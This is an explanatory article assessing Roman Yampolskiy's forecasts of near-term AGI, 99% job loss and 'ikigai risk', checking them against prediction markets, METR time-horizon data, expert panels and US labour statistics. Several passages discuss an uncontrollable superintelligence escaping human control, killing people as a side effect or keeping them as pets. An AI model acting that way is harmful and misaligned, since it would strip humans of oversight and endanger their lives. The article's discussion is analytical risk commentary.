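# Roman Yampolskiy on when AGI will arrive, mass unemployment and the loss of meaning

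## Who Roman Yampolskiy is and what he predicts

Roman Yampolskiy is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. He works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and his university credits him with coining the term in 2011. His doctoral research, as he explained in the University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024), was on security for online poker sites, where he wrote algorithms to detect bots (programs that play in place of a person). The bots kept getting better, detection did not always keep up, and he began to wonder what would happen once programs could match people at everything. He spent years working on ways to control such programs. In September 2026, he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that it took him "almost a decade" to conclude that nobody could. He argues for that conclusion in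 his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024).

Yampolskiy's interviews reach a far larger audience than his papers do. In them he predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in a year or two, that it will be able to do almost all human work, and that people who survive its arrival may lose their sense of purpose.

### The terms

AGI is AI that can do the work a human can do in any domain. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, Yampolskiy proposes that a machine qualifies if nobody can find a task that a human can do and it cannot. If told to learn to drive, speak Chinese or play the guitar, it does. In an April 2026 interview on the British podcast Triggernometry, transcribed by Singju Post (2026), he gave a more practical version, describing AGI as a "drop-in employee". A company adds it to its workplace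 chat, and within weeks it is doing its share of the work like any new hire.

Superintelligence is AI that is better than all humans in all domains. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task. A pocket calculator is a very small example, since it adds better than anyone alive but can't do other kinds of task.

Yampolskiy does not always use these terms consistently. He told Fridman that people had begun to say AGI when they meant superintelligence, but he also argued that the systems of 2024 were already smarter than an average human when averaged across all common tasks, so that "under that definition we have it". That looser definition would not support his prediction about jobs. A system can do very well on average and still fail at some part of nearly every occupation, and it is not a drop-in employee if the employer still needs a person to handle those failures.

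In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen, and observers read the prices as probabilities. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reaches AGI by 2030. If the contract trades at 52 cents, the implied chance is about 52%. Konstantin Kisin, one of the Triggernometry hosts, quoted roughly that figure from the exchange Kalshi. Yampolskiy often cites prediction markets, though he seems to use the term loosely to include forecasting sites where nobody bets.

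The last distinction is between capability, which is what AI could do, and deployment, which is what employers use it for. A program may be able to handle all of a firm's bookkeeping years before the firm uses it, because the auditors object, the software contract has three years to run, or the owner trusts the bookkeeper. Yampolskiy relied on the same distinction when he told Triggernometry that, according to some people, AGI already exists and "We just haven't deployed it yet."

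### How the three claims depend on one another

On timing, he said in that April interview that AGI "could be a year or two" away and called 2030 "somewhat conservative".

Yampolskiy predicts mass unemployment because an AI that could replace a human employee would cost almost nothing, work around the clock and bring no lawsuits. "Why would I ever hire another human?" he asks. He expects jobs done on a computer to disappear as soon as AGI exists, and physical jobs perhaps three years later, because somebody has to build the robots. He thinks a few occupations will survive because customers want a human being, and his usual example is prostitution. In 2025 he said that 99% of workers could lose their jobs.

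Yampolskiy calls the risk of losing purpose ikigai risk, or i-risk, after the Japanese word *ikigai*, which means roughly what makes a life worth living. Many people find ikigai in a job they like, are good at and know to be useful. If machines do all such jobs better, people may have money and time but nothing to do that matters to anyone.

Yampolskiy argues that AGI will come soon and supply nearly free labour, and that paid work will then end and people will lose their purpose along with it. Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. AGI could arrive in 2027 and leave most people employed for a long time afterwards, because unemployment depends on whether employers deploy AGI as well as on what it can do. Yampolskiy tends to cover this step in a single sentence. He says that computer work "can be automated the moment we have that", which is a claim about capability, but he treats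 the hiring decision as settled too.

Purpose depends only partly on employment. Yampolskiy told Fridman that an artist whose work could no longer compete with what machines produce would lose something. That could happen to an artist who still has a salary or never had one. The date also affects purpose directly, because he worries partly that everything would change within one generation, too fast for people to work out another way to live. If AGI took sixty years to spread through the economy, the same job losses would threaten meaning much less.

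The two claims also require different levels of AI. Human-level AI is enough to replace office workers. When Yampolskiy explains the loss of purpose, he usually has superintelligence in mind, a machine better than any human at both mathematics and poetry. He argues that people could not control such a machine, so he doubts they would survive long enough to feel useless next to it.

### Where these futures stand among the ones he fears

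Yampolskiy sorts the dangers of superintelligence into three kinds. Existential risk is that everyone dies. Suffering risk, which he considers somewhat worse, is that everyone lives but wishes they were dead. He has mentioned a sadist who uses AI to torture people without end, and a machine curious about pain. The third is ikigai risk, the loss of meaning, which he called "the best outcome of three" in a 2024 interview with the University of Louisville.

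Kisin asked Yampolskiy to imagine a superintelligence that produces everything people want and looks after them like well-loved pets. Yampolskiy said this could happen, but noted that owners also neuter their pets and have them put to sleep. He still called it "one of the better outcomes", according to Singju Post's transcript, because the alternatives are extinction and mass suffering. He also ranks the loss of almost every job among the better outcomes, though listeners may take it for his central warning.

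He was most explicit about this with Hagens on 1 September 2026. He said that human-level agents could automate any cognitive job and eventually all physical labour, and that education for the sake of a job would stop making sense. Hagens asked whether he expected this or merely thought it possible. Yampolskiy answered that it was "one of the best outcomes", since people would still be alive and have free labour to enjoy. He added that he did not think the world could have both free labour and controlled superintelligence.

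His reasoning behind that remark seems to be that if nobody builds general superintelligence, people will still have tools that make them more productive, and presumably they will go on working. If somebody does build it, he doubts that current methods will make it friendly. For machines to do all the work while people live comfortably on the proceeds, AI would have to be general enough to replace everyone and obedient enough to keep serving them, and he thinks that combination is unachievable. His claims about jobs and meaning therefore describe futures he considers unlikely to last.

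They could still come true for a while, because companies might use AGI for some years before anything smarter escapes human control. His dates allow for such a period, though not obviously a long one. He told Hagens that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, could begin around 2027, and that he did not know how long it would take "to fully blow up". If it took less than the roughly three years he allows for robots to catch up, there would not be time for mass unemployment among plumbers.

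He has not always distinguished between these two futures. In 2024 he recommended narrow AI tools and, in the next sentence, promised that "Free labor, physical and cognitive" would make society rich. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) repeats both remarks. But a tool that does one job cannot staff a hospital or an accounts department, and it is hard to see where the free labour would come from without the general systems he wants nobody to build. His remarks to Hagens are more consistent.

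Yampolskiy's best case is that he is wrong and people find a way to control superintelligence in time. Their biggest remaining problem would then be what to do with their wealth, health and spare time, which is roughly a milder form of ikigai risk.

### The 99.9% figure

Yampolskiy is best known for putting the probability of human extinction from AI at 99.9% or higher. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) presented this in October 2026 as a forecast for the next century. A month earlier, when Hagens asked whether he had changed his odds, Yampolskiy said the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared it to the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would put at zero, and said the nines in his number likewise don't correspond to any measured property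 of an AI model.

That explanation is consistent with what he said two years earlier. The phrase "99.99 and many more nines" comes from Fridman's introduction to their 2024 conversation. When Fridman asked for a probability over a hundred years, Yampolskiy replied with the same analogy, that safety would require the most complex software ever written to work on the first try and then have no bugs for a century or more. His prediction is also conditional on somebody building general superintelligence, a condition missing from the headline.

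Even with the condition restored, Yampolskiy's explanation does not fully support his number. If controlling a superintelligence is impossible, people would almost certainly lose control, but extinction is a further step. Yampolskiy himself says that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, and that people might end up as happy pets or abused ones. His partial answer is that a chess player facing a much stronger opponent cannot foresee the moves but can foresee the result. He also argues that a machine could kill people without hating them. For example, it might freeze the planet because computers run better in the cold. But the chess comparison assumes that somebody must lose, and people kept as happy pets would not be extinct. The figure is easier to defend as the chance that people would lose control than as the chance that they would die out.

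### What he wants instead

Yampolskiy does not oppose AI as such. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy* page, he wrote that a superintelligence aligned with human values "would be the greatest invention ever made". He thinks nobody can build one, so he wants narrow tools instead. His standard example is protein folding, where developers train an advanced model only to work out the shape a protein takes. The model does not drive cars or play chess, and a human decides what to use it for. Developers could then do the same for one disease after another. He told Hagens that in practice this means developers would stop training on all available data and stop trying to build the most capable system in the shortest time. He expects narrow tools to deliver most of the benefits people hope to get from AI.

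Yampolskiy now wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. "A pause is not enough," he said in his interview with The Great Simplification. He used to demand less. In 2024 he said that nobody should develop such systems until somebody could prove that a safety mechanism would scale to any level of intelligence, and as late as October 2025 his university reported that he was calling for a pause until controls exist. The new demand changes what he is asking governments to sign, but it may make little practical difference, because he believes the proof is impossible and a pause that depended on it would never end.

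He accepts that one company cannot stop alone, since its competitors would carry on. Every leading lab would have to stop at once, under pressure from the United States and China. Yampolskiy grants that the usual objection, that China would not stop, has some force while AI remains a tool below human level, because smarter drones win battles. He thinks the objection fails past that point, because an uncontrolled superintelligence is equally dangerous whoever builds it, and leaders who want to keep their power have good reason not to create something that would take it from them.

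The harder obstacle is money, because investors are funding the same replacement of workers that he predicts. He told Triggernometry that they put trillions into companies with revenues of about $15 billion because those companies promise free labour within two years, and he valued that labour at something like $10 trillion a year. The labs are selling it as a drop-in employee. Under the ban he proposes, some people would still lose their jobs to narrow tools, but nobody would build the drop-in employee, and paid work would not end. His three predictions describe what he expects if governments ignore his advice.

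## When he expects AGI, and what the date rests on

When interviewers ask Yampolskiy for a date, he usually answers with other people's forecasts. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, Fridman asked him how far off AGI was, and he began, "I don't know for sure." He then said that prediction markets were forecasting 2026, that he had heard the same from the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, and that "maybe we're two years away". His date therefore depends on the accuracy of those sources and his reading of them.

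### His dates since 2013

Yampolskiy's early papers gave much longer forecasts. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) said that many researchers expected AGI within twenty to one hundred years, and the journal version of January 2015 repeated the range. In about May 2024, just after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Yampolskiy recalled in John Koetsier's podcast interview *AGI: solved already?* that people "used to say" 20 or 30 years, but said that prediction markets and "top people" were now at three to five. On Fridman's show a few weeks later, the figure was two years.

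In September 2025 he told Steven Bartlett on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that AGI would arrive by 2027, again citing prediction markets and the heads of the labs. According to the show description for Mentor Sessions' *It's not war or disease that ends the world*, from 2026, he expects human-level AI in two to three years. In April 2026 he said "a year or two" on *Triggernometry*. Later in the conversation he supposed that the markets' estimate was four years, and said "I'll give you 4 years."

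His latest dated forecast is for superintelligence. On The Great Simplification in September 2026, Hagens asked for the odds that somebody would build it, and Yampolskiy said the labs would get there "probably next year". He later gave "two, three years" as the timescale of the existential risk. When Hagens returned to 2027, a few minutes after the first answer, Yampolskiy said only that recursive self-improvement could start around then.

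| When | Where | What he expected | Years ahead | Whom he cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Sotala and Yampolskiy | AGI between 2033 and 2113 | 20 to 100 | "Many researchers" |
| May 2024 | Koetsier | AGI between 2027 and 2029 | 3 to 5 | Prediction markets, "top people" |
| June 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | AGI in 2026 | 2 | Prediction markets, heads of Anthropic and DeepMind |
| September 2025 | The Diary of a CEO | AGI by 2027 | About 2 | Prediction markets, lab heads |
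| 2026 | Mentor Sessions | Human-level AI in 2028 or 2029 | 2 to 3 | – |
| April 2026 | Triggernometry | AGI in 2027 or 2028; 2030 on the markets' figure | 1 to 2; 4 | Prediction markets, lab leaders |
| September 2026 | The Great Simplification | Superintelligence in 2027, or self-improvement starting then | About 1 | Leading labs |

Between 2015 and 2024, Yampolskiy's estimate of the time left until AGI fell from decades to a few years. It has hardly changed since. In the twenty-two months between his Fridman and Triggernometry interviews, it shortened by at most a year. Geoff Nielson, host of the podcast Digital Disruption, suggested to Yampolskiy that superintelligence might be "perpetually two years away". Nielson's question also covered jobs, and Yampolskiy answered only that part.

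### Why the gap stays the same

The complaint predates Yampolskiy's interviews. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) assigned a median date to each of a set of past predictions and used these dates to test two popular beliefs. It found no support for the belief that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. It did find that forecasters tend to place AI 15 to 25 years after the time of their prediction, and that experts' dates resembled those of amateurs and those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

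A two-year gap can at least be tested quickly. Less than a month of 2026 remains, and the lab leaders Yampolskiy cited for that date do not think AGI has arrived. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. If 2026 was Yampolskiy's own forecast, it has almost certainly failed, at least for the kind of AGI that could replace an employee. But he said "maybe" and attributed the date to others.

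One defence of Yampolskiy is that he reports his sources honestly, and their forecasts did change. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had grown longer over the previous year, but by the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back towards shorter ones. Wiblin's example is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

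But if Yampolskiy had been reporting expert opinion accurately, his figure would have lengthened and then shortened again, and it stayed near two years throughout. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, on 9 September 2025, the same month as the Bartlett interview. Even Kokotajlo was arguing only that AGI could come by 2029. The markets and the "top people" are also unlikely to have all moved from three-to-five years to two in the few weeks between Koetsier's interview and Fridman's. Yampolskiy seems to have been summarising a general impression, or quoting answers to different questions on different days.

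Hassabis's remark that he was "updating nearer and nearer", reported by The Free Press Journal, raises a further doubt. If he reached 2028 or 2029 by moving his date closer, he was probably not predicting 2026 two years earlier, yet Yampolskiy told Fridman he had heard roughly that date from Hassabis.

Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, has instead kept roughly the same date. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* has him predicting 2028 in 2009 and standing by it in 2012. He was still close to that date in November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His predicted date was nineteen years away in 2009 and is now about one year away, though it may turn out to be wrong.

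### The case for a short date

Yampolskiy has his own reasons for expecting AGI soon. He told Koetsier that AI research was about seventy years old and that most of the progress had come in the last 5% of that time, which is three or four years. He saw no diminishing returns from larger models, since each one was much more capable than the one before. By April 2026 he was calling progress "hyper-exponential" because AI had begun to help with the research. In September he told Hagens that the labs had in effect built a junior machine-learning researcher, which could write code, run experiments and choose settings for the next model to try. When Hagens asked whether shortages of energy or materials might get in the way, Yampolskiy said he thought AI was too close to human level for that and that the cost of running it was collapsing.

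The best measurements support him on speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that it completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

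If the doubling continues, models would complete month-long software tasks around September 2027 and year-long ones in the autumn of 2028. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly six times 27 hours, so reaching it would take 2.6 more doublings, or nine to ten months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times 27 hours, which would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. The projected dates are very close to Yampolskiy's, and this is a better argument for them than any he gives.

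That trend is still a long way from AGI. The threshold is success half the time, and an employer would not keep someone who failed half their assignments. Where a computer can check the answer, as with much software, a company can run the model several times and keep the attempt that works. Otherwise it has to pay a person to judge the results. Software is also unusually well suited to AI, and the drop-in employee has to handle other office work too. Wiblin found the recent evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it first appears, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. But METR reported improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may be closing too.

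More people would also agree with Yampolskiy's remark about superintelligence in 2027 now than a year ago. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligence could come as soon as the following year, because AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI.

### What the prediction markets measure

Kisin quoted Yampolskiy a Kalshi price of about 52% for OpenAI reaching AGI by 2030, up 13 points since the start of the year. That price implies that the date with even odds is close to 2030. The contract covers only one company, so the chance that any lab gets there must be somewhat higher and the date somewhat earlier. Still, "a year or two" is hard to derive from that price. Yampolskiy was disagreeing with the market when he called 2030 "somewhat conservative", so he cannot also cite it as support.

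A price also depends on what would make the contract pay out. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, traders in *Will we get AGI before 2026?* at one point put the chance at 5%. The question defined AGI as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can, and it was to resolve "yes" if somebody created such a system and publicly announced it before 1 January 2026. A lab that built AGI but kept it secret would not count. The definition gave no test for "any intellectual task", so traders had to guess what AI would be able to do, what a company would announce, and whether the person settling the question would accept it.

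Metaculus, a forecasting site where nobody bets, avoids some of this vagueness by listing tests, but its two best-known AGI questions set very different ones. For the "weakly general" version, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), do well on a reading-comprehension test and the mathematics sections of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A program could pass all of these tests and still be useless to an employer. Tests for the harder version include a long Turing test with hostile judges and having a robot assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Forecasters have generally placed the easier milestone years before the harder one. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the markets were "saying 2026 for AGI" but did not specify which question he meant.

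### Whether the lab leaders are independent evidence

Lab leaders give dates that are fairly close together. A table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists 2027 to 2029 for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and 2028 to 2030 for Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who no longer works for a lab. The paper attributes the differences between forecasters largely to the lack of an agreed definition. By late 2026 Hassabis was predicting 2028 or 2029. Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he roughly means AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can.

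These people see models that the public does not, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they also use their forecasts to raise money. Yampolskiy himself attributes the trillions invested in the labs to their promise of free labour. If that promise supports the labs' valuations, it is weak evidence that the labour will be available by the dates they forecast.

The suspicion fits Legg less well, because he published his 2028 date in 2009, before DeepMind existed, and so could not have been using it to sell the company's shares. Still, people who believe AGI is near are more likely than others to found companies to build it, so a survey of founders would find short timelines even if all of them were sincere.

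Altman's motives are harder to judge. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported in December that Altman had described humanity as "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In the same interview, Altman said governments would have to limit how intelligent models could become relative to people. An executive interested only in sales would have little reason to ask for such a limit, although calling a product dangerously powerful is also a way to advertise it. Either way, his forecast is little help in checking Yampolskiy's because, as Sanders noted, the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date.

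When Yampolskiy cites both prediction markets and lab leaders, he is probably counting some of the same evidence twice. Traders read what Altman and Hassabis say, and a contract on OpenAI is partly a bet on what OpenAI will announce.

### A panel that expects to wait until mid-century

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, assuming that AI reaches this level this century.

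The panel's forecast is about twenty years later than Yampolskiy's dates, but they forecast different things. A drop-in employee only has to be as good as an ordinary new hire, while the panel's AI has to beat nine professionals in ten in every occupation. Falling short in a single occupation would delay the panel's milestone, so an AI could take over most office work in 2030 and still not meet it until 2045.

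The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's November figures, either of which might well have led it to give earlier dates. But the medians leave out the possibility that the milestone comes after 2100 or never, and including it would push them later.

These differences probably do not account for the whole twenty years, because Yampolskiy's strict definition includes physical work, which the panel left out, and is in that respect harder to satisfy. If the panel's members expected AI that met his definition by 2027, they would have to think that going from ordinary competence to the 90th percentile would take another two decades. Few people who expect AI to improve itself believe that. Most of the panel evidently disagrees with Yampolskiy about the speed of progress as well as the definition.

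The date can also depend on cost. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) counted a system as AGI only if it could do nearly all human work at human cost or less. Its authors were enthusiasts who said they were investing their careers in AI, yet they still put the chance below 1%. They wrote before most of the progress that METR has measured, so their estimate deserves little weight now. The cost condition still matters for Yampolskiy, because his prediction about jobs assumes an AI that is nearly free. A system that could do everything, but at a higher cost than a salary, would meet his definition of AGI and replace hardly anyone.

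### Which definitions would let him be wrong

Yampolskiy gave Fridman a third definition of AGI, besides his strict one and the looser one that averages over all common tasks. He said a truly universal intelligence should be able to do things humans cannot, such as learn to talk to dogs.

Under the averaging definition, his dates can't turn out wrong, because AGI had already arrived when he gave them. He made the same case to Koetsier, saying that no single person can speak every language, write poetry, make art and play games as well as a model can. He also compares AI with a human who has only paper and a pencil, without the internet or another AI to help, which makes the standard even easier to meet. This is a reasonable way to describe how broad the models' abilities are, but it gives no reason to expect anything in particular in 2026 or 2027.

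He was similarly loose about GPT-5. He told Koetsier it sounded as though it would be "pretty close" to AGI "if it's not there yet". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and a month later he told Bartlett that AGI would come by 2027.

The drop-in employee is the definition that makes his dates testable, because an employer could soon see whether the system did its job without a person stepping in to help. By that standard, the 2026 date is wrong unless such a system appears before the end of the month. The 2027 date could still be right, and the METR trend makes it more plausible than it seemed when he gave it to Bartlett.

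His strictest test would take longer to pass because it includes physical tasks, which require a body, and he puts robots about three years behind software. If AI became able to do office work in 2027, his estimate would imply AGI in this full sense around 2030, the date he called conservative.

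## Whether AI will take almost all jobs

Yampolskiy made his best-known prediction about work on *The Diary of a CEO* in September 2025, when he said he was not talking about 10% unemployment, "which is scary, but 99%". He then expected AGI by 2027. He argued that once a company can get a drop-in employee for a $20 subscription, or for nothing, it makes no sense to hire people for most jobs. He expected computer work to be automated first, because software can do it without a body, and physical work to follow when humanoid robots catch up. The only jobs left would be those where customers want a human "for whatever reason".

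Part of this is true almost by definition, because if AGI can do any work a human can, no job is beyond it. Yampolskiy made the same point when he expected AGI much later than he does now. In the University of Louisville's *Possibilities behind artificial intelligence being explored at UofL* (2016), he gave 2045 as the likely date and said that "once we get to the human level, everything goes". We would still need evidence that AGI would cost less than a person, that capable robots would soon follow, and that employers would switch.

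Yampolskiy's five-year estimate for humanoid robots could mean 2030 or 2032. IBTimes UK's *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'* quotes him as saying that they are "maybe five years behind", which gives 2032 if counted from AGI in 2027. The Northeast Herald quotes another sentence from the interview, in which he said robots could take over all physical labour "in five years". Counting from the interview, that gives 2030. By April 2026 he had cut the lag to about three years, which would put the end of physical work in 2030 or 2031 if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028.

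On Triggernometry he said that, besides prostitution, he expects jobs to survive for martial arts teachers, tutors, meditation teachers and hiking guides. He thought a podcaster as famous as Joe Rogan would keep his audience, but that a newcomer would struggle against an AI that had read all of a guest's papers. These people would keep their jobs because customers prefer them, even if a machine were better at the work. That preference may not last in every job, though. IBTimes UK lists counselling among the jobs that might survive, but when Francis Foster, the show's other host, brought up AI therapists, Yampolskiy said that apparently nobody needs a body to be good at that job.

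Yampolskiy's 99% is probably best read as "nearly everyone", since his argument gives no reason for exactly 1% of workers to keep their jobs. If one worker in twenty had a job because customers wanted a human, unemployment would be 95%. The share of people with jobs might even grow, because people who pay very little for machine-made goods would have more to spend on human company, provided they had an income. Yampolskiy thinks governments could provide that income by taxing AI and robots.

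### How a capability became a deadline

Yampolskiy expected that AI would very quickly become capable of replacing most people in most occupations, but he said this "doesn't mean it will be automated in practice." Companies often leave a technology unused for years, he said, so "we may have a lot more time with jobs." His example was the video phone, which engineers had built by the 1970s but hardly anyone owned until the iPhone.

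Much of the coverage left out this qualification. Shibu (2025), in *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*, reported in Entrepreneur that Yampolskiy had warned of 99% unemployment by 2030. Burleigh (2025), in *AI expert says it’s ‘not a question’ that AI will take over*, wrote in Fortune that AI and robots would replace 99% of work within five years. The Indian broadcaster NDTV ran the headline *AI To Eliminate 99% Of Jobs By 2030, Warns Top Expert*, and the Northeast Herald's headline changed the date to 2027, the year he had given for AGI itself.

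IBTimes UK was more accurate. It quoted the qualification, crediting it to the television station KRON4, and explained that the warning was about capability and set no fixed deadline. But it still said in its headline that the reader's job had five years left.

Virk (2026) was still repeating the error in October, when he wrote in *Will AI Take All Of Our Jobs* that his friend Yampolskiy had predicted a "job apocalypse" within 24 months that would leave only five jobs. Yampolskiy's estimate for AGI was roughly two years, but he expected robots to take longer. The five "jobs" on Virk's list are also whole categories, one of which covers art, music and writing.

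Yampolskiy is partly to blame for the confusion, because he called it 99% unemployment when he meant that machines *could* do 99% of jobs. Reporters who repeat the number are quoting him correctly. His claim is that AI and robots will be able to do nearly all work by the early 2030s, and that people will lose their jobs at some later time he does not specify.

### What 99% would look like in the statistics

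About 163.6 million Americans had jobs in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If 99% of them lost their jobs, about 1.6 million would still be working.

The official unemployment rate might never show it. The bureau counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks (people on temporary layoff need not look). It then divides their number by the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. If all 162 million kept looking, they and the 7.1 million already unemployed would make up 99% of the labour force, and the rate would match Yampolskiy's number. But people tend to stop looking when there are no jobs to find. If only 70,000 people were still looking, the rate would be 70,000 divided by a labour force of about 1.7 million, or 4.1%, the same as the actual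 rate in October.

In practice, some people would keep looking for work, especially if their benefits required it, so the rate would be somewhere in between. A better measure is the employment-population ratio, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job. It was 59.3% in October and would fall to 0.6%.

The same thing happened on a tiny scale in November. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people had left the labour force, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

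### Whether new jobs would replace the old ones

The most familiar objection is that machines have destroyed occupations for two centuries and people have found others. Virk calls the idea that AI will take every job a myth with a kernel of truth. He accepts that AI already does some office work better than people, but argues that the myth leaves out how technology raises productivity and moves people into different work. He also notes that Americans had the same fear about earlier machines, and then about computers.

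Yampolskiy replies that AGI, unlike earlier machines, would be a worker rather than a tool, so it could take the new jobs as well. In an example Burleigh quotes, he says that two years earlier people had told artists to learn to code. When AI learned to code, the advice changed to becoming a prompt engineer, someone who writes instructions for AI, but then AI got better at that too. He concluded that "you cannot retrain" if every job is going.

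For AGI in the strict sense, this is a good reply. The historical pattern held because people could still do some things better than each new machine, so it gives little guidance about a machine that does everything better. The reply is much weaker for the AI of the next few years, which will still have gaps that people can fill. Yampolskiy himself half-jokingly gave Triggernometry the example of rentahuman.com, a website where people do tasks for bots. Geoffrey Hinton also expects mass unemployment. He accepts that AI will create new jobs but thinks it will remove far more, Fortune reported.

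### Whether scarce computing power would keep people employed

A less familiar objection, based on comparative advantage, applies even if AI is better at everything. The economist David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even with a partner that makes every product more cheaply. The gain depends on what each side gives up to do a task.

Suppose a server can either do drug research worth $50,000 a day or prepare 100 sets of accounts. A bookkeeper prepares one set a day and can't do drug research. If servers are scarce, a firm that puts one on accounts gives up $50,000 of research, or $500 for each set. The firm does better paying the bookkeeper $300 a day and leaving the server on research, even though the server is a hundred times faster at accounts.

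The bookkeeper's position gets worse as servers become plentiful. Once the research has all the servers it needs, a firm can rent an extra one at the market price. If a server rents for $1,000 a day, a set of accounts costs $10, so nobody will pay the bookkeeper more than $10 a day. If the rent is $100 a day, the limit is $1. Comparative advantage means there is some wage at which a person is worth hiring, but that wage may be too low to live on.

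Yampolskiy assumes that computing power is already cheap when he cites a $20 monthly subscription. That is about 95 cents a day over 21 working days. If the subscription did a whole job, an employer would pay a person at most roughly 95 cents a day for the same work.

Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that the cost of running AI was collapsing. Hagens had asked about energy and materials, not wages, but the remark partly answers the argument from comparative advantage, because falling costs lower the wage at which people can compete. Still, replacing 162 million American workers would take an enormous number of chips, and demand could keep prices high for years after the first AGI. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect people to have work during those years, but a much weaker reason to expect it afterwards.

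### How reliable a drop-in employee would have to be

An AI that does four-fifths of a job to an employer's standard can still be a poor choice, because somebody who could have done the work has to spend time finding the faulty fifth. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, a Futurism article, that even the best models were still producing output that ended up "creating more work, not less".

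Robots would raise the same problem. If a robot packed a part every minute and failed 4% of the time, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to stand nearby to fix them. Yampolskiy's three-year lag also has to include the time needed to build the robots, which can't be copied like software.

### The labour market so far

If AI were already replacing office workers in large numbers, unemployment among graduates would probably be rising, because so many of them work at computers. In October 2026 the rate for Americans aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.6%, down from 2.7% in August. The October rate for those who had finished only high school was 3.8%. Professional and business services, a sector full of desk jobs, had added 269,000 jobs since October 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The information sector, which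 includes software publishing, lost about 33,000 jobs from August to October, most of them in August.

November's figures were weaker, with a loss of 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of roughly 90,000. Rainey reported that the government had also cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. But the November loss is well within the margin of error, since the bureau treats a monthly change as statistically significant only at about 122,000. The economist Dean Baker, interviewed in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), pointed out that growth had averaged 47,000 jobs a month over three months. With net immigration close to zero, he said, that was enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. He was not discussing AI, but his explanation accounts for slow job growth without it. Rainey credited AI investment with helping manufacturing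 add 13,000 jobs.

Kisin told Yampolskiy about an effect that these totals could miss. Business owners he knew were not laying anyone off, but they had stopped hiring, and some expected to replace ten departing employees with five. That would hurt young people first. The number of unemployed Americans looking for their first job rose from 702,000 in August to 818,000 in September, then fell to 778,000 in October, but three months of uneven figures don't show much. Wilkins wrote that there was little evidence of AI's effect on jobs, and that any slowdown in hiring was hard to separate from the economic downturns that followed the pandemic.

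Yampolskiy's prediction is about what happens once AGI arrives, so this evidence doesn't refute it, but it is relevant to his confidence that employers would switch to AI at once. Public models can already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, yet the graduate unemployment rate has barely moved. Either the models are still too unreliable to replace people or firms are slow to use them, and the employment figures don't show which.

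### How his forecast compares with others

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a much smaller prediction in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. At 20%, about 34 million Americans would be looking for work, nearly five times as many as in October. Virk compares this with the Great Depression, when the rate reached about 25%. Burleigh considerably overstated Amodei's forecast by leaving out "entry-level". Eighteen months after Amodei made the forecast, unemployment is 4.0%, though most of the five years remain.

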